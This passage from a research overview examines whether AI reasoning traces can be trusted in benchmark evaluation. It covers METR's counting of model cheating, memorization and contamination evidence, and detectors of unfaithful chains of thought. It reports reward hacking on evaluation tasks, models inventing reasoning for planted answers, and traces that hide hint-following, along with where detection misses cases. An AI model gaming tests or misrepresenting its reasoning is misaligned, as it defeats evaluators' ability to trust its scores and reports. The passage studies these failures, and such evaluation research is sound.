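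None of the three treatments measures what the model could have done without cheating. Counting cheating as failure assumes the model would otherwise have failed, and counting it as success assumes it would have succeeded. Leaving the attempts out works only if the model cheats equally often on tasks it can and can't solve, and it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the figures a robust measurement. Based on other benchmark results and the general trend, it believes the model's abilities are not far beyond those of its competitors.

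METR does not say how it identified the cheating attempts. It had access to the model's raw reasoning traces, and it reports that the model reasoned about the test environment, but neither fact shows that it used the traces to count the attempts.

In 2025, METR had another model check outputs from one set of tasks for suspected cheating, and looked for suspiciously high scores in another set. Both methods flagged many runs without cheating, so people reviewed the results. In a comparison on runs from an older Claude model, both methods found the same two real cases, the monitoring model alone found two more, and the score check alone found one. For MALT, a collection of 10,919 agent transcripts, METR (2025) also used keyword searches.

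The traces can make the final review much easier. According to METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), cheating is sometimes obvious because the model describes its strategy, but in other cases the reviewer needs to know the task well and read the code closely. It can also be unclear what counts as cheating. One model wrote code to read stored answers that didn't exist, and METR still counted the attempt as cheating.

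The US standards agency NIST likewise recommends reviewing transcripts for cheating, with AI tools to help when there are too many to read. A transcript records the model's actions as well as its words, so a reviewer can catch a model that extracts the hidden answer without mentioning it. But under METR's usual rule, only detected cheating counts as failure, so any cheating attempt that the reviewers missed still counts as a success in the 11.3-hour estimate.

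## Traces that reveal a remembered solution

The graders in the last section looked for mistakes, but a trace can also count against generalization when it contains something correct that the problem did not supply. Suppose the bakery problem left out the number of rolls on a tray, and a model still multiplied 5 trays by 12 and arrived at 6 bags. A dozen is a natural guess, so this would be weak evidence that the model had seen the problem before. If the missing number were 17 and the model used 17, the evidence would be much stronger.

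### Colour names in a table of digits

ARC Prize (2025), which runs the ARC puzzle benchmark, gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think the puzzle grids as arrays of whole numbers. The instructions mentioned neither ARC nor colours, yet the model's reasoning included the line "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." ARC uses these colours for 3 and 6 when it shows the puzzles to people.

Nothing about the digit 3 suggests green. Even a model that knew ARC's ten colours, but not which digit stood for which, would have only a 1 in 90 chance of matching two digits correctly by guessing. So the model had evidently learned the colour code and recognized the puzzles by their format. ARC Prize concludes that the model has seen a lot of ARC data.

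Using the colour names doesn't show that the model remembered the particular puzzle. ARC's public puzzles have been online since 2019, and a model, like a person, could learn the colours from them without seeing the puzzle in the test. Knowing the colour code also doesn't reveal any puzzle's rule. Some of the unpublished puzzles have passed through commercial systems and may have leaked, but the colour names are not evidence of that.

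Familiarity with the format still weakens the benchmark's premise that nobody can prepare for its tasks. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) argue in *ARC Prize 2025* that a reasoning model can now overfit to a benchmark without memorizing any test items, as long as it has trained on many public puzzles that closely resemble the private ones. They believe this is happening with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, but they can't tell whether developers intended it or how much it raises scores. GPT-5.2 scored lower on ARC-AGI-1 when symbols replaced the digits, but the drop is at best a rough indication of how much.

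Keeping test problems secret is therefore not enough if they are the same kind as the public ones. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grid puzzles with interactive environments where the model must explore and work out the goal.

### A parameter the task never named

In one programming benchmark, part of the solution came from knowledge outside the task. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks drawn from bug reports in public Python projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and it succeeds if its change passes hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently. Engineers found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Some tests require a function name or feature that the task never mentions, so they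 reject correct fixes.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One involved Django, a web framework. The hidden tests used a new parameter, `edit_only`, which the task did not explicitly ask for. In its trace, GPT-5.2 wrote of an "`edit_only` parameter maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2". It also wrote that it was working on a development version of Django 4.1, and it predicted that the hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

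OpenAI takes this as a sign that the model knew Django's release notes, which describe the changes in each version. Knowledge of the parameter is a more serious problem for the benchmark than knowledge of ARC's colour names, because the tests required the parameter. But many programmers read these public notes, so a model could know about `edit_only` without having seen the benchmark task or its official fix. The model's uncertainty about the version is at least as consistent with general knowledge of Django as with a memorized fix.

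### Asking models to recite the fix

The trace therefore did not show whether models had memorized the fixes themselves, or whether the problem went beyond one model and a few tasks. To test recall directly, OpenAI gave GPT-5 each task's ID, description, official fix and tests, and 15 turns to get another model to reveal what it remembered. GPT-5 could vary the instructions and write the beginning of the other model's reply. One judge model rated how much new information about the task each reply contained, and another checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away. People then reviewed the strong examples that OpenAI published.

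All three models in this test reproduced details of some tasks.

- GPT-5.2 received a task number and part of a sentence about a missing username. It wrote the official fix, which also checks for a missing password, although the hint said nothing about passwords.
- Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function changed in another task and quoted a comment from the code word for word.
- Gemini 3 Flash received only a task number. It reproduced details of the task description and the corrected rule for valid usernames, including the line numbers of the change.

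The Claude example is weaker evidence of a memorized fix because the official fix deleted the comment and the lines below it. Claude may have memorized the project's old source code instead. The GPT-5.2 and Gemini examples contain new code from the fix. A similar test for multiple-choice questions hides one answer option and asks the model to restore it. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes earlier experiments that used this test and reports that leading commercial models restored missing MMLU options far more often than expected by chance.

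A model that can recall a solution when questioned may not use that memory when it attempts the task normally. The `edit_only` trace shows a model using outside knowledge, but only on one task, so the two findings are stronger evidence together. OpenAI also reports evidence that models succeed more often on problems they saw in training, but it does not estimate how much of the best score at the time, 80.9%, came from memory.

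### Why a clean trace proves little

Reading more traces could not have replaced the recall test, because GPT-5.2 could have added `edit_only` to the code without mentioning where it came from. The addition would then have looked like a lucky guess or a sensible design choice. In mathematics, a model can write out a remembered solution as a derivation in which every step follows from the problem, so the trace contains no unexplained step that would suggest recall.

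An unexplained detail in a trace can be strong evidence that the model remembered the solution, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that it didn't. As a made-up example, suppose a model remembers the solutions to 40% of the problems in a benchmark, and an unexplained detail appears in 10% of the traces for those problems and in 0.5% of the others. If a trace contains such a detail, the probability that the model remembered the solution rises from 40% to 0.04/(0.04 + 0.003), or 93%. If it doesn't, the probability falls only to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.597), or about 38%, because most traces of remembered solutions don't contain such a detail either.

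A detail is stronger evidence of memory when it is harder to guess. In another SWE-bench task, the tests require a function called `get_annotation`, and OpenAI acknowledges that some models might think of creating one. A model is very unlikely to guess a line number. Even a detail that is hard to guess shows only that the model remembered something, which may be the format, background knowledge or the solution itself.

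### Changing a familiar problem

Changing a problem can test for memorization even when the model's trace doesn't reveal it, because a memorized solution should fail on the changed problem. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) applied this idea to school mathematics questions from GSM8K, turning them into templates with replaceable names and numbers. Models generally did worse when the numbers changed.

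A model can pass this test by applying a familiar method to new numbers without checking whether the method suits the problem. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) therefore presents two variants of each of 279 problems from the hardest level of MATH, a collection of competition questions. The simple variant can be solved with the same method as the original, while the hard variant looks almost the same but requires a different method. Both variants have new answers, so reciting the original answer always fails.

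| Model | Original | Simple variant | Hard variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

The two top-scoring reasoning models scored about the same on the simple variants as on the original problems. MetaMath, an older model specialized in mathematics, did not. On problems from MATH's training set, its score fell from 32.3% on the originals to 7.3% on the variants. On problems from the test set, it scored 5.2% on the originals and 7.8% on the variants. Its advantage on the training problems disappeared when they were changed, which points clearly to memorization.

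The drop on the hard variants is more difficult to interpret because they also require more advanced mathematics. Even a model with no memory of the originals could do worse on them, but the traces can help show whether a model was recalling a solution.

In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three are picked at random. The probability that the three are in consecutive seats is 1/12. In the hard variant, the three present in order, and the first and third must both sit next to the second. The second presenter must therefore have the middle of three consecutive seats, which cuts the probability to a third, or 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet restated the new condition correctly, but then reduced it to "three consecutive seats" and answered 1/12. It was right in half of its 20 attempts, and 30% of its errors were of this kind.

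The researchers inspected 20 errors from each of two models, chosen from problems where the model had solved the original or the simple variant. They attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude's to memory. With only 20 cases, o1-mini's true rate could plausibly be from about 19% to 64%. Telling a remembered method from a simple misreading also takes judgement. Re-asking iGSM problems showed a similar tendency towards the usual question, but in that case the researchers knew exactly what the training data contained.

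### Easier problems and old answers

If a model fails a changed problem that is easier than the original, added difficulty can't explain the failure. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) presents 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles, meant to be as trivial as possible. In one classic puzzle, a dog crosses a river without getting wet because the river is frozen. The variant takes place on a hot, rainy day.

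| Model | Correct answers on the 149 variants |
|---|---|
| o3 | 59.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.3% |
| GPT-4o | 29.5% |

The models were nearly perfect on the original puzzles. The researchers say that most errors came from repeating the old solution or overcomplicating the new one. But their detailed classification of reasoning steps covered only 50 traces from small open models, so it doesn't establish that all of o3's failures were recall. Some variants also have debatable answers. The researchers rewrote 43 of the more open-ended ones to narrow the possible answers, and in the dog puzzle the solver now chooses whether a frozen river or a bald dog is more likely.

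A trace can show how a model returns to a remembered solution. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) altered the Fibonacci puzzle, in which a pair of rabbits multiplies month after month, by making the rabbits "permanently infertile", so the population never changes. A reasoning model dismissed this reading as trivial, reinterpreted the rabbits as "temporarily infertile", and went back to the Fibonacci numbers. Its trace contains both the altered premise and the point where the model replaces it. A model without reasoning training answered correctly.

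Newer models still look for tricks that aren't there, though to very different degrees. In *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), nine models answered real riddles and questions that look like riddles but have no trick. They looked for a trick in 82.7% of the trials with real riddles and in 49.7% of the trials without one. Gemini 3.1 Pro read the large majority of the questions without a trick literally, while every other model looked for a trick in more than a third of them. Average accuracy under lenient marking ranged from 58.5% for DeepSeek V3.1 to 91% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

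The study suggests that the models may be retrieving the answers to real riddles from memory. But the researchers wrote the questions that have no trick specifically for the study, so the models had no existing answers to retrieve. On those questions, as with ARC's colours, the models seem to have recognized a type of problem and responded to the type.

### Memory that the full trace hides

Changing the numbers can also fail to reveal a remembered solution, because a capable model may solve the new version. Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *The Illusion of Reasoning* by removing the trace. They forced models to answer at once, for example by beginning the reply with "The final answer is", and compared the original questions with versions that had new wording and numbers. In one original question, a stack of 6 books is 12 inches thick with 80 pages to the inch, so each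 book averages 160 pages. In the new version, a stack of 5 notebooks is 15 inches thick with 90 pages to the inch, so each notebook averages 270 pages.

Both models in the table had trained on the MATH and GSM8K questions, as their developers confirmed. GSM1K is a similar collection published after the models' training ended. All the scores are for answers given without a reasoning trace.

| Model and questions | Original | New wording only | New wording and numbers |
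|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH | 49.3% | 43.1% | 31.3% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, MATH | 37.3% | 30.0% | 20.4% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, GSM8K | 29.7% | 27.3% | 21.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GSM1K | 23.3% | not tested | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, GSM1K | 16.0% | not tested | 18.3% |

Qwen2.5-Math scored 18 points higher on the MATH questions it had trained on than on equivalent questions with new numbers. On GSM1K, the difference was about one point. When the models wrote full traces, their scores on the original and new versions did not differ significantly. A reader of those traces would have seen competent derivations and no sign that the model had memorized many of the answers.

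When the models wrote a trace, they did just as well on new numbers, so memory had given them little measurable advantage in the normal setting. Contamination therefore doesn't always inflate a score. In another experiment, Lan and colleagues produced both contamination and inflated scores by fine-tuning models on reworded versions of half the questions in a benchmark. Accuracy rose on that half but stayed stable on the other.

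The middle column affects how memorization should be defined. Much of the advantage on MATH survived heavy rewording, so these models had linked the answer to the content of the question. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines memorization more narrowly, as near-exact retrieval that typically survives only small changes in wording. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) likewise says that a model relying on memory may fail on a paraphrase. Changing the question's meaning is a better test than changing its wording, because the new meaning makes the remembered answer wrong.

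Lan and colleagues also convert each gap into a "contamination confidence". If p is the probability of a gap at least this large without contamination, and p is below about 0.37, then

B = 1/(−e · p · ln p) and confidence = B/(B + 1).

For p = 0.01, B is about 8 and the confidence is 0.89. The name "confidence" is misleading, because B is the most that such a p-value could favour contamination, which makes 0.89 an upper bound. The confidence also approaches 1 for a tiny gap in accuracy if the benchmark is large enough, so the size of the gap is a better measure of how much the model remembers.

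### Retrieval and reasoning in the same trace

The remaining approach is to plant a memory and examine how it affects the trace. *Reasoning or Retrieval?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) took multiple-choice questions that open reasoning models got right and fine-tuned the models to associate each question with a wrong answer. When the models later gave the planted answer, they often wrote a trace that argued for it. The training had included no reasoning for these answers, so the models must have made up the argument on the spot.

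This is direct evidence that a model can present a remembered answer as the result of reasoning. The answers here were wrong, so a careful reader could find the flaw. Recall would be harder to detect if the remembered answer were right, as with correct hints.

Models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's traces justified planted answers more often than models trained with reinforcement learning, and small models did so more often than large ones. The two groups come from different model families, so the training method may not be the only cause. A comparison within one of the imitating models, R1-Llama-8B, avoids this difference. The researchers planted a memory of one wrong answer in the model and inserted a false tip for another into its trace. The model gave the planted answer 38.1% of the time and the tip's answer 37.8%. After reinforcement learning on mathematics and logic questions, these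 rates fell to 26.2% and 25.9%.

Wang and colleagues also found where in the network the two influences compete by identifying the attention heads (components that carry information between tokens) whose activity best predicted whether the model would give the planted answer. Replacing the activity of the top 5% of heads with activity from the original model restored the original answer in 87.2% of cases, compared with 5.3% for randomly chosen heads. These memories came from eight rounds of deliberate training, so the rates don't estimate how often models rely on memories from ordinary training.

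Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time*, studied ordinary memories in OLMo 2, a model whose training text is public and searchable. At each token of interest, they checked whether, among its 20 most likely choices, the model preferred those that often appear in the training text with each of three contexts: the words immediately before, the earlier parts of the trace, and the question. In one counting problem, the model wrongly wrote that a fruit was "appearing 5 times". Its preferences among the 20 choices at "5" closely matched how often each one follows "appearing" in the training text, with a rank correlation of 0.81. The correlation for the question was only 0.03.

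On ordinary GSM8K questions, the preceding words had the strongest correlation for 67.3% of the wrong tokens. The researchers describe this as memorization causing up to 67% of errors, but the figure doesn't support that. They always label one of the three contexts as the strongest, even if all three correlations are weak, so the shares add up to 100% whatever caused the errors.

The correlations help somewhat in locating errors. The token with the highest score was one of the wrong tokens in 31.2% of faulty steps, compared with 14.2% for a random choice. But a high score isn't a general sign of bad reasoning, because common patterns mislead only when they don't fit the problem. Correct steps had higher scores than incorrect ones on familiar problems, and lower scores on unusual ones. The method also requires the full training text, which developers of frontier models do not publish.

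## How far the checks can be trusted

A reader usually can't tell from a trace alone whether the model reproduced a memorized solution, followed a hint or settled on its answer early. The checks for these are sometimes wrong, and their errors affect any figure based on them.

Take the earlier example of a model with 80% accuracy and a checker that passes the traces behind 75% of its correct answers. Suppose that, on a sample of traces whose validity is already known, the checker passes 95% of the valid ones and 25% of the invalid ones. If v is the true share of valid traces, then

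0.95v + 0.25(1 − v) = 0.75,

so v is 71%, and the valid-and-correct rate is 57% instead of 60%. If the checker passes half of the invalid traces, v drops to 56% and the rate to 44%. This correction works only if the error rates come from traces like the ones under test.

### Three classifiers on the same traces

A hint test involves judging whether each trace acknowledges the hint. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, used three classifiers to judge this for the same 10,276 traces from 12 open models. In each case, the model had switched to a wrong answer suggested by a hint.

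- A keyword search looked for 38 patterns, such as "the professor suggested". It counted 74.4% of the traces as acknowledging the hint.
- The same search, followed by a vote of three language models on the traces it missed, counted 82.6%.
- Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, counted 69.7%.

The gap between the last two varied greatly with the kind of hint. The table also gives Cohen's kappa (κ), which measures agreement beyond chance.

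| Hint | Search plus vote | Claude Sonnet 4 | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% | 0.06 |
| The model's earlier reply | 68.6% | 35.5% | 0.11 |
| Metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% | 0.36 |
| Unauthorized access | 88.4% | 79.4% | 0.35 |
| Leaked grader | 80.6% | 77.7% | 0.42 |

For hints based on an opinion, the two classifiers agreed on 56.5% of traces. But one of them labels almost every trace "yes", so they would agree on 53.7% by chance, which gives κ = (0.565 − 0.537)/(1 − 0.537) = 0.06.

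The search plus vote and Claude disagreed on 885 of these traces, and in 883 of them only the search plus vote counted the hint as acknowledged. In a typical case, the model writes that a professor suggested B, analyses the chemistry and says that it also arrives at B. The search detects the mention of the professor, while Claude treats the analysis as the model's stated reason.

Both verdicts are useful. For a reader looking for leaked answers, a mention of the hint is enough warning. But the model chose B only after seeing the hint, so a trace that gives the chemistry as the reason is probably inaccurate. Claude's stricter standard is therefore closer to the definition of a faithful trace.

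The choice of classifier also changes which models look most faithful. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 under the search plus vote (98.9%) but seventh under Claude (68.3%), while OLMo-3.1-32B rises from ninth to third. DeepSeek-R1 scores 94.8% under the search plus vote and 74.8% under Claude. Chen and colleagues reported 39% for it, using a different prompt and model version. The rates for each kind of hint in *Lie to Me*, the companion study, match those from Claude, so a more lenient classifier would have made most of them higher.

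Young's figures for the keyword search alone are not quite consistent. The overall rate is 74.4%, but the rates for the five kinds of hint average about 82% when weighted by the number of traces. The figures for the other two classifiers are consistent. Young recommends reporting a range from at least two classifiers, along with their full prompts. The expense is small, since running Claude on all the traces cost less than $50. But the study has no human labels, so it can't show which classifier is most accurate.

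### How experts labelled faithfulness

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, provide human labels for over 1,000 traces from four models. The questions cover logic, common misconceptions, algebra and biology. Two experts labelled each trace as faithful or unfaithful. They couldn't observe how the models reached their answers, so they looked for visible signs of two problems:

- *post-hoc reasoning*, for example arguing at length for the chosen option while barely considering the others;
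- *spurious reasoning chains*, for example skipping an essential step or reversing a conclusion without explanation.

The experts first worked separately, then discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they couldn't resolve. Their agreement was high (κ between 0.81 and 0.97), but it was measured after the discussions, so it doesn't show how often two experts would agree independently. It also doesn't show whether their labels match what happened inside the model.

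Some labels are debatable. In one example, the question is what "coma" originally stood for. The trace gives the word's origin as the Greek for deep sleep and ends with the correct answer, that it didn't stand for anything. The experts marked the trace unfaithful for overturning earlier reasoning without explanation, although none of its steps contradicts another.

The signs also mix up whether a trace is faithful with whether its reasoning is valid. Under the guidelines, a trace with errors can still be faithful, but the most common sign of unfaithfulness was a skipped step, at 24%. A model that guesses and writes down its guess has left a gap in the argument without misreporting anything. This affects one of the study's most relevant findings for generalization, that 20.2% of traces were unfaithful on biology questions the researchers class as in distribution, compared with 73.9% on those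 they class as out of distribution. Some of that increase may come from traces that accurately record worse reasoning on unfamiliar questions.

### Which detectors matched the experts

Shen and colleagues tested eleven detection methods, including random guessing as a baseline. They report F1, which combines the share of flagged traces that are unfaithful with the share of unfaithful traces that the method flags. Suppose 20 of 100 traces are unfaithful and a method flags 30, 15 of them correctly. The two shares are then 50% and 75%, and F1 is 60. The table gives F1 for four of the methods on two sets of questions.

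| Questions and model | Random guessing | Removing steps | Inserting mistakes | Language model judging the whole trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra, Llama 3.1 8B | 37.4 | 46.2 | 66.7 | 67.8 |
| Algebra, Qwen2.5 7B | 40.7 | 22.7 | 59.2 | 73.3 |
| Algebra, GPT-4o-mini | 10.1 | 44.4 | 42.6 | 54.5 |
| Algebra, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.6 | 15.4 | 40.0 | 41.6 |
| Misconceptions, Llama 3.1 8B | 42.7 | 50.4 | 60.7 | 69.7 |
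| Misconceptions, Qwen2.5 7B | 34.8 | 47.5 | 38.5 | 76.1 |
| Misconceptions, GPT-4o-mini | 28.6 | 35.7 | 45.5 | 52.6 |
| Misconceptions, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.8 | 44.9 | 38.5 | 50.9 |

Language models acting as judges did best overall. Inserting mistakes worked fairly well on algebra, where each step usually depends on the one before, and less well on knowledge-based questions. Methods based on token probabilities did worst. There were exceptions to this ranking. On Gemini's biology traces, for example, removing steps scored 66.7 and the judge scored 42.5.

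The judges' advantage may come partly from how the experts made their labels. The paper's evaluation prompt describes the same two problems that the experts looked for, so a judge can match the experts by reading the text the same way, even when both are wrong about the model.

The evidence that stronger models are harder to judge is mixed. Shen and colleagues conclude that stronger models write more deceptive traces, because the judges' F1 scores were lower on GPT-4o-mini and Gemini. But F1 tends to be lower when unfaithful traces are rarer, as the scores for random guessing show. On algebra, the judge beat random guessing by 44 points for GPT-4o-mini and by only 30 for Llama.

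### Correct and wrong answers

A detector can match many of the labels just by flagging traces that end in a wrong answer. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) analyses a later release of the FaithCoT-Bench data, in which 233 of the 340 traces labelled unfaithful (69%) ended in a wrong answer. The paper scores detectors by AUC, where random guessing scores 0.5. The table covers 633 traces from Llama and Qwen.

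| Detector | All answers | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing only whether the answer is wrong | 0.696 | – | – |
| Removing steps | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.470 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.771 | 0.832 | 0.635 |

Removing steps did worse than guessing, because the answers in faithful traces tended to depend *less* on individual steps. This is another effect of the accuracy problem with editing tests. On wrong answers, the judge was detectably better than chance, but none of the automatic measures was. The judge did much worse on wrong answers than on correct ones, scoring 0.679 and 0.830 respectively on the full set of 1,303 labelled traces.

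The judge works best on traces with correct answers, where a reader of benchmark scores needs it because only correct answers count towards the score, but it would still raise many false alarms. With an AUC of 0.83, a cut-off that catches three-quarters of the unfaithful traces typically also flags about a quarter of the faithful ones. The release has 107 unfaithful and 682 faithful traces with correct answers, so the judge would flag about 80 unfaithful traces and 170 faithful ones, and about two-thirds of its warnings would be wrong.

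The labels also need checking. Shen and colleagues' preprint reports 185 unfaithful traces among 790 correct answers (23%), but the later release has 107 among 789 (14%). Until the maintainers corrected it in July 2026, the documentation also swapped the codes for correct and wrong answers, so anyone who relied on it would have reversed the two groups.

Artificial examples cannot easily replace human labels. Angdembay and colleagues told seven open models to justify a given answer, and probes could distinguish the resulting traces from ordinary solutions in every model. But such probes gave no reliable signal on the expert-labelled traces from Llama and Qwen. Probes trained on answers that had changed after a hint transferred in some cases. A detector that recognizes deliberate rationalization may therefore miss natural rationalization, although problems with the expert labels could also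 explain the result.

The hint-based examples have a weakness too. Each trace came from a question that the model first got wrong, then got right when given a hint that it didn't mention. When the models tried these questions once more without the hint, they solved 59% of them, so many of the supposedly borrowed answers were within the models' own ability.

### Nine tasks that are hard to judge from the text

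*When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short* (2026) tests detectors on nine tasks, which Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues describe in an earlier account of the project. Each task has familiar and out-of-distribution test data, and its labels come from running a model many times rather than from experts' impressions of the text.

In one task, Qwen3-32B answers each multiple-choice question 50 times without a hint and 50 times with a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain option. If the remark greatly increases how often the model picks that option, the researchers label the matching answers as hint-following. If it makes almost no difference, they label the answers as independent. A detector must then classify an answer from a single trace. The professor's option is always correct, so the detector can't distinguish the two kinds by checking whether the answer is correct.

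The score for this task is the share of hint-following traces that the detector catches, multiplied by the share of independent traces that it clears. A detector that catches 80% and clears 60% scores 0.48. Random guessing scores 0.25, and flagging every trace scores 0.

On familiar questions, GPT-5.2 scored 0.77 at distinguishing hint-following traces from independent ones by reading them, without any labelled examples. Its score fell to 0.46 on everyday physical problems, such as how to remove marker from a wall. A simple classifier based on word frequencies fell from 0.65 to 0.40. An attention probe, which reads the model's internal activity over the whole trace, scored 0.60 on familiar questions and 0.67 on the new ones. The new set had only 20 questions, so the scores on it are imprecise. The two kinds of trace also come from different questions, so a detector could partly succeed by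 recognizing which questions the model finds hard.

The trained methods did not hold up equally well on the other tasks.

- **Stopping soon.** Given part of a trace, a detector predicts whether the model will finish reasoning within 100 tokens. The probes had AUCs above 0.90 even when they had trained on different kinds of problem. GPT-5.2 predicted an early stop almost every time and scored below chance on the combined measure.
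- **Deferring to the user.** On moral dilemmas, the best methods scored above 0.8 at detecting answers that changed to match the user's opinion. On a new task about sarcasm, the probes and GPT-5.2 fell to about chance, while the word-frequency classifier declined least.
- **Certainty midway.** A detector estimates how evenly the model's probability is spread over the answer options partway through a trace. The attention probe explained 42% of the variation on familiar questions. On the new sets, every method typically did worse than always predicting the average.

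Some of these failures came from a poorly placed cut-off. On the sarcasm task, AUC fell much less than the combined score, so the detectors could still rank traces to some extent. But the cut-off the researchers had chosen on moral dilemmas no longer fitted. Anyone applying a detector to a new benchmark therefore needs some labelled traces from it to reset the cut-off and measure the error rates.

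The later paper adds human reviewers and an AI agent with tools for examining the model's internals. The reviewers and the language models that read the traces were often no better than chance, and no single method was best on every task. A combination of methods, chosen by their results on familiar data, beat the human baseline on out-of-distribution data in six of seven tasks.

These results show that a plausible reading of a trace needs testing against known cases before anyone relies on it. They don't show that reading traces is usually no better than guessing, because the researchers deliberately looked for tasks where it falls short. Some of these tasks, such as judging from a single trace whether its answer is unusual for the model, may be impossible.

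### Graders who know the answer

The experts in FaithCoT-Bench could see each model's final answer, and Angdembay and colleagues think the experts plausibly knew whether it was right. Graders who know an answer is wrong are more inclined to look for faults in the reasoning than to treat gaps as harmless, as they might if the answer were right. This may partly explain why unfaithful labels are concentrated on wrong answers.

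Researchers could measure the bias directly by having two groups grade the same traces, one with the answer key or a reference solution and one without. Neither FaithCoT-Bench nor the later analysis includes this comparison, so neither shows how large the effect is. Ivanova and colleagues provide indirect evidence that correctness influences judgements. When they allowed the professor to be wrong, language models detected hint-following with an AUC above 0.96, often by checking whether the answer was right, so the final version uses only correct hints.

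Hiding the answer makes a grader check each line to find out whether the solution works. In the bakery trace where two errors cancel, a grader who knows that 6 is right may skim the arithmetic.

A capable grader may work out the answer even without the answer key. In Angdembay and colleagues' study, GPT-4o-mini never saw the key, yet its unfaithfulness scores predicted wrong answers with an AUC of 0.684. Removing the final answer from the trace also helps little if the last step reveals it.

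Grading without a reference solution also takes more skill and time. A grader can use a reference solution to spot a missing case or an unproved claim. Without one, a grader who can't solve the problem may accept a fluent but invalid argument. But a grader who has one may reject a valid solution because it takes another route. Grading twice, first without the reference solution and then with it, would show how much the verdict depends on it.

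### What a summary rules out

Many commercial models return only a summary of their reasoning. A summary can omit a faulty step or fill a gap in the argument, so checking it doesn't reliably show whether the original trace was sound. The summary's length also doesn't show how long the model reasoned.

Most editing tests, including two of the three that Liu and colleagues use, require the original reasoning trace. The answer-only baseline can still be run if the developer lets users turn reasoning off. Shen and colleagues ran editing tests on GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using steps that the models wrote in their ordinary replies, but did not run the methods based on token probabilities on either model. Probes require access to the model's internal activity, which developers of closed models don't share.

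Outsiders who see only a summary of the reasoning trace can still run half of the hint test. *Towards Agentic Failure Analysis*, which tested GPT-4o among other models, measures separately whether a planted bias makes a correct answer wrong and whether the trace refers to the bias. Outsiders can measure the first from answers alone, but a summary can reveal the second only if it mentions the bias. Tests that reverse questions or alter problems need only the answers, so they work as well as they would with the full trace.

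A user can also ask for a complete solution in the visible reply and grade that. This tests whether the model can produce a valid argument, which is often what a benchmark is meant to establish, but not whether the hidden reasoning followed the same argument. To check the hidden reasoning, outsiders need the developer to give them access to the original traces, which METR had for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The checks compared

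In the table, a closed model is one that outsiders can use but whose internals they can't inspect. They may see only a summary of its reasoning.

| Check | What it needs | Property tested | Main confound | Works on closed models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program that checks each step | Artificial problems and a fixed trace format | Valid trace | Small slips in format count as failures | Only for visible solutions in the required format |
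| Person or model grading the steps | The problem and the full text | Valid trace | Knowing the answer; different standards for minor errors | Yes for visible solutions, no for hidden traces |
| Answer-only baseline | A way to turn reasoning off | Trace dependence | Strong models can answer without a trace | Only if the developer allows it |
| Cutting, altering or rewording the trace | The original trace and a way to replace it | Trace dependence | Accuracy without the trace; text unlike the training data | Only for reasoning in the ordinary reply |
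| Giving the trace to another model | The original trace and a second model | Trace dependence in the second model | The trace gives away the answer | A closed model can receive a trace, but can't supply a hidden one |
| Planted hints | Control of the prompt; the trace, to check for acknowledgement | Faithful trace | What counts as acknowledgement; chance changes of answer | Effect on the answer: yes. Acknowledgement: only partly |
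| Reversed questions | Pairs of questions with opposite answers | Faithful trace, indirectly | Ambiguous questions; different facts recalled | Yes |
| Model judging faithfulness | The full trace and a labelled sample | Faithful trace, indirectly | Whether the answer is right | Not reliably from a summary |
| Probes | Internal activity and labelled examples | Faithful trace, indirectly | The model may not use what the probe finds; cut-offs may not transfer | No |
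| Altered problems | New versions with known answers | Correct answer under a stated change | The new version may be harder | Yes |
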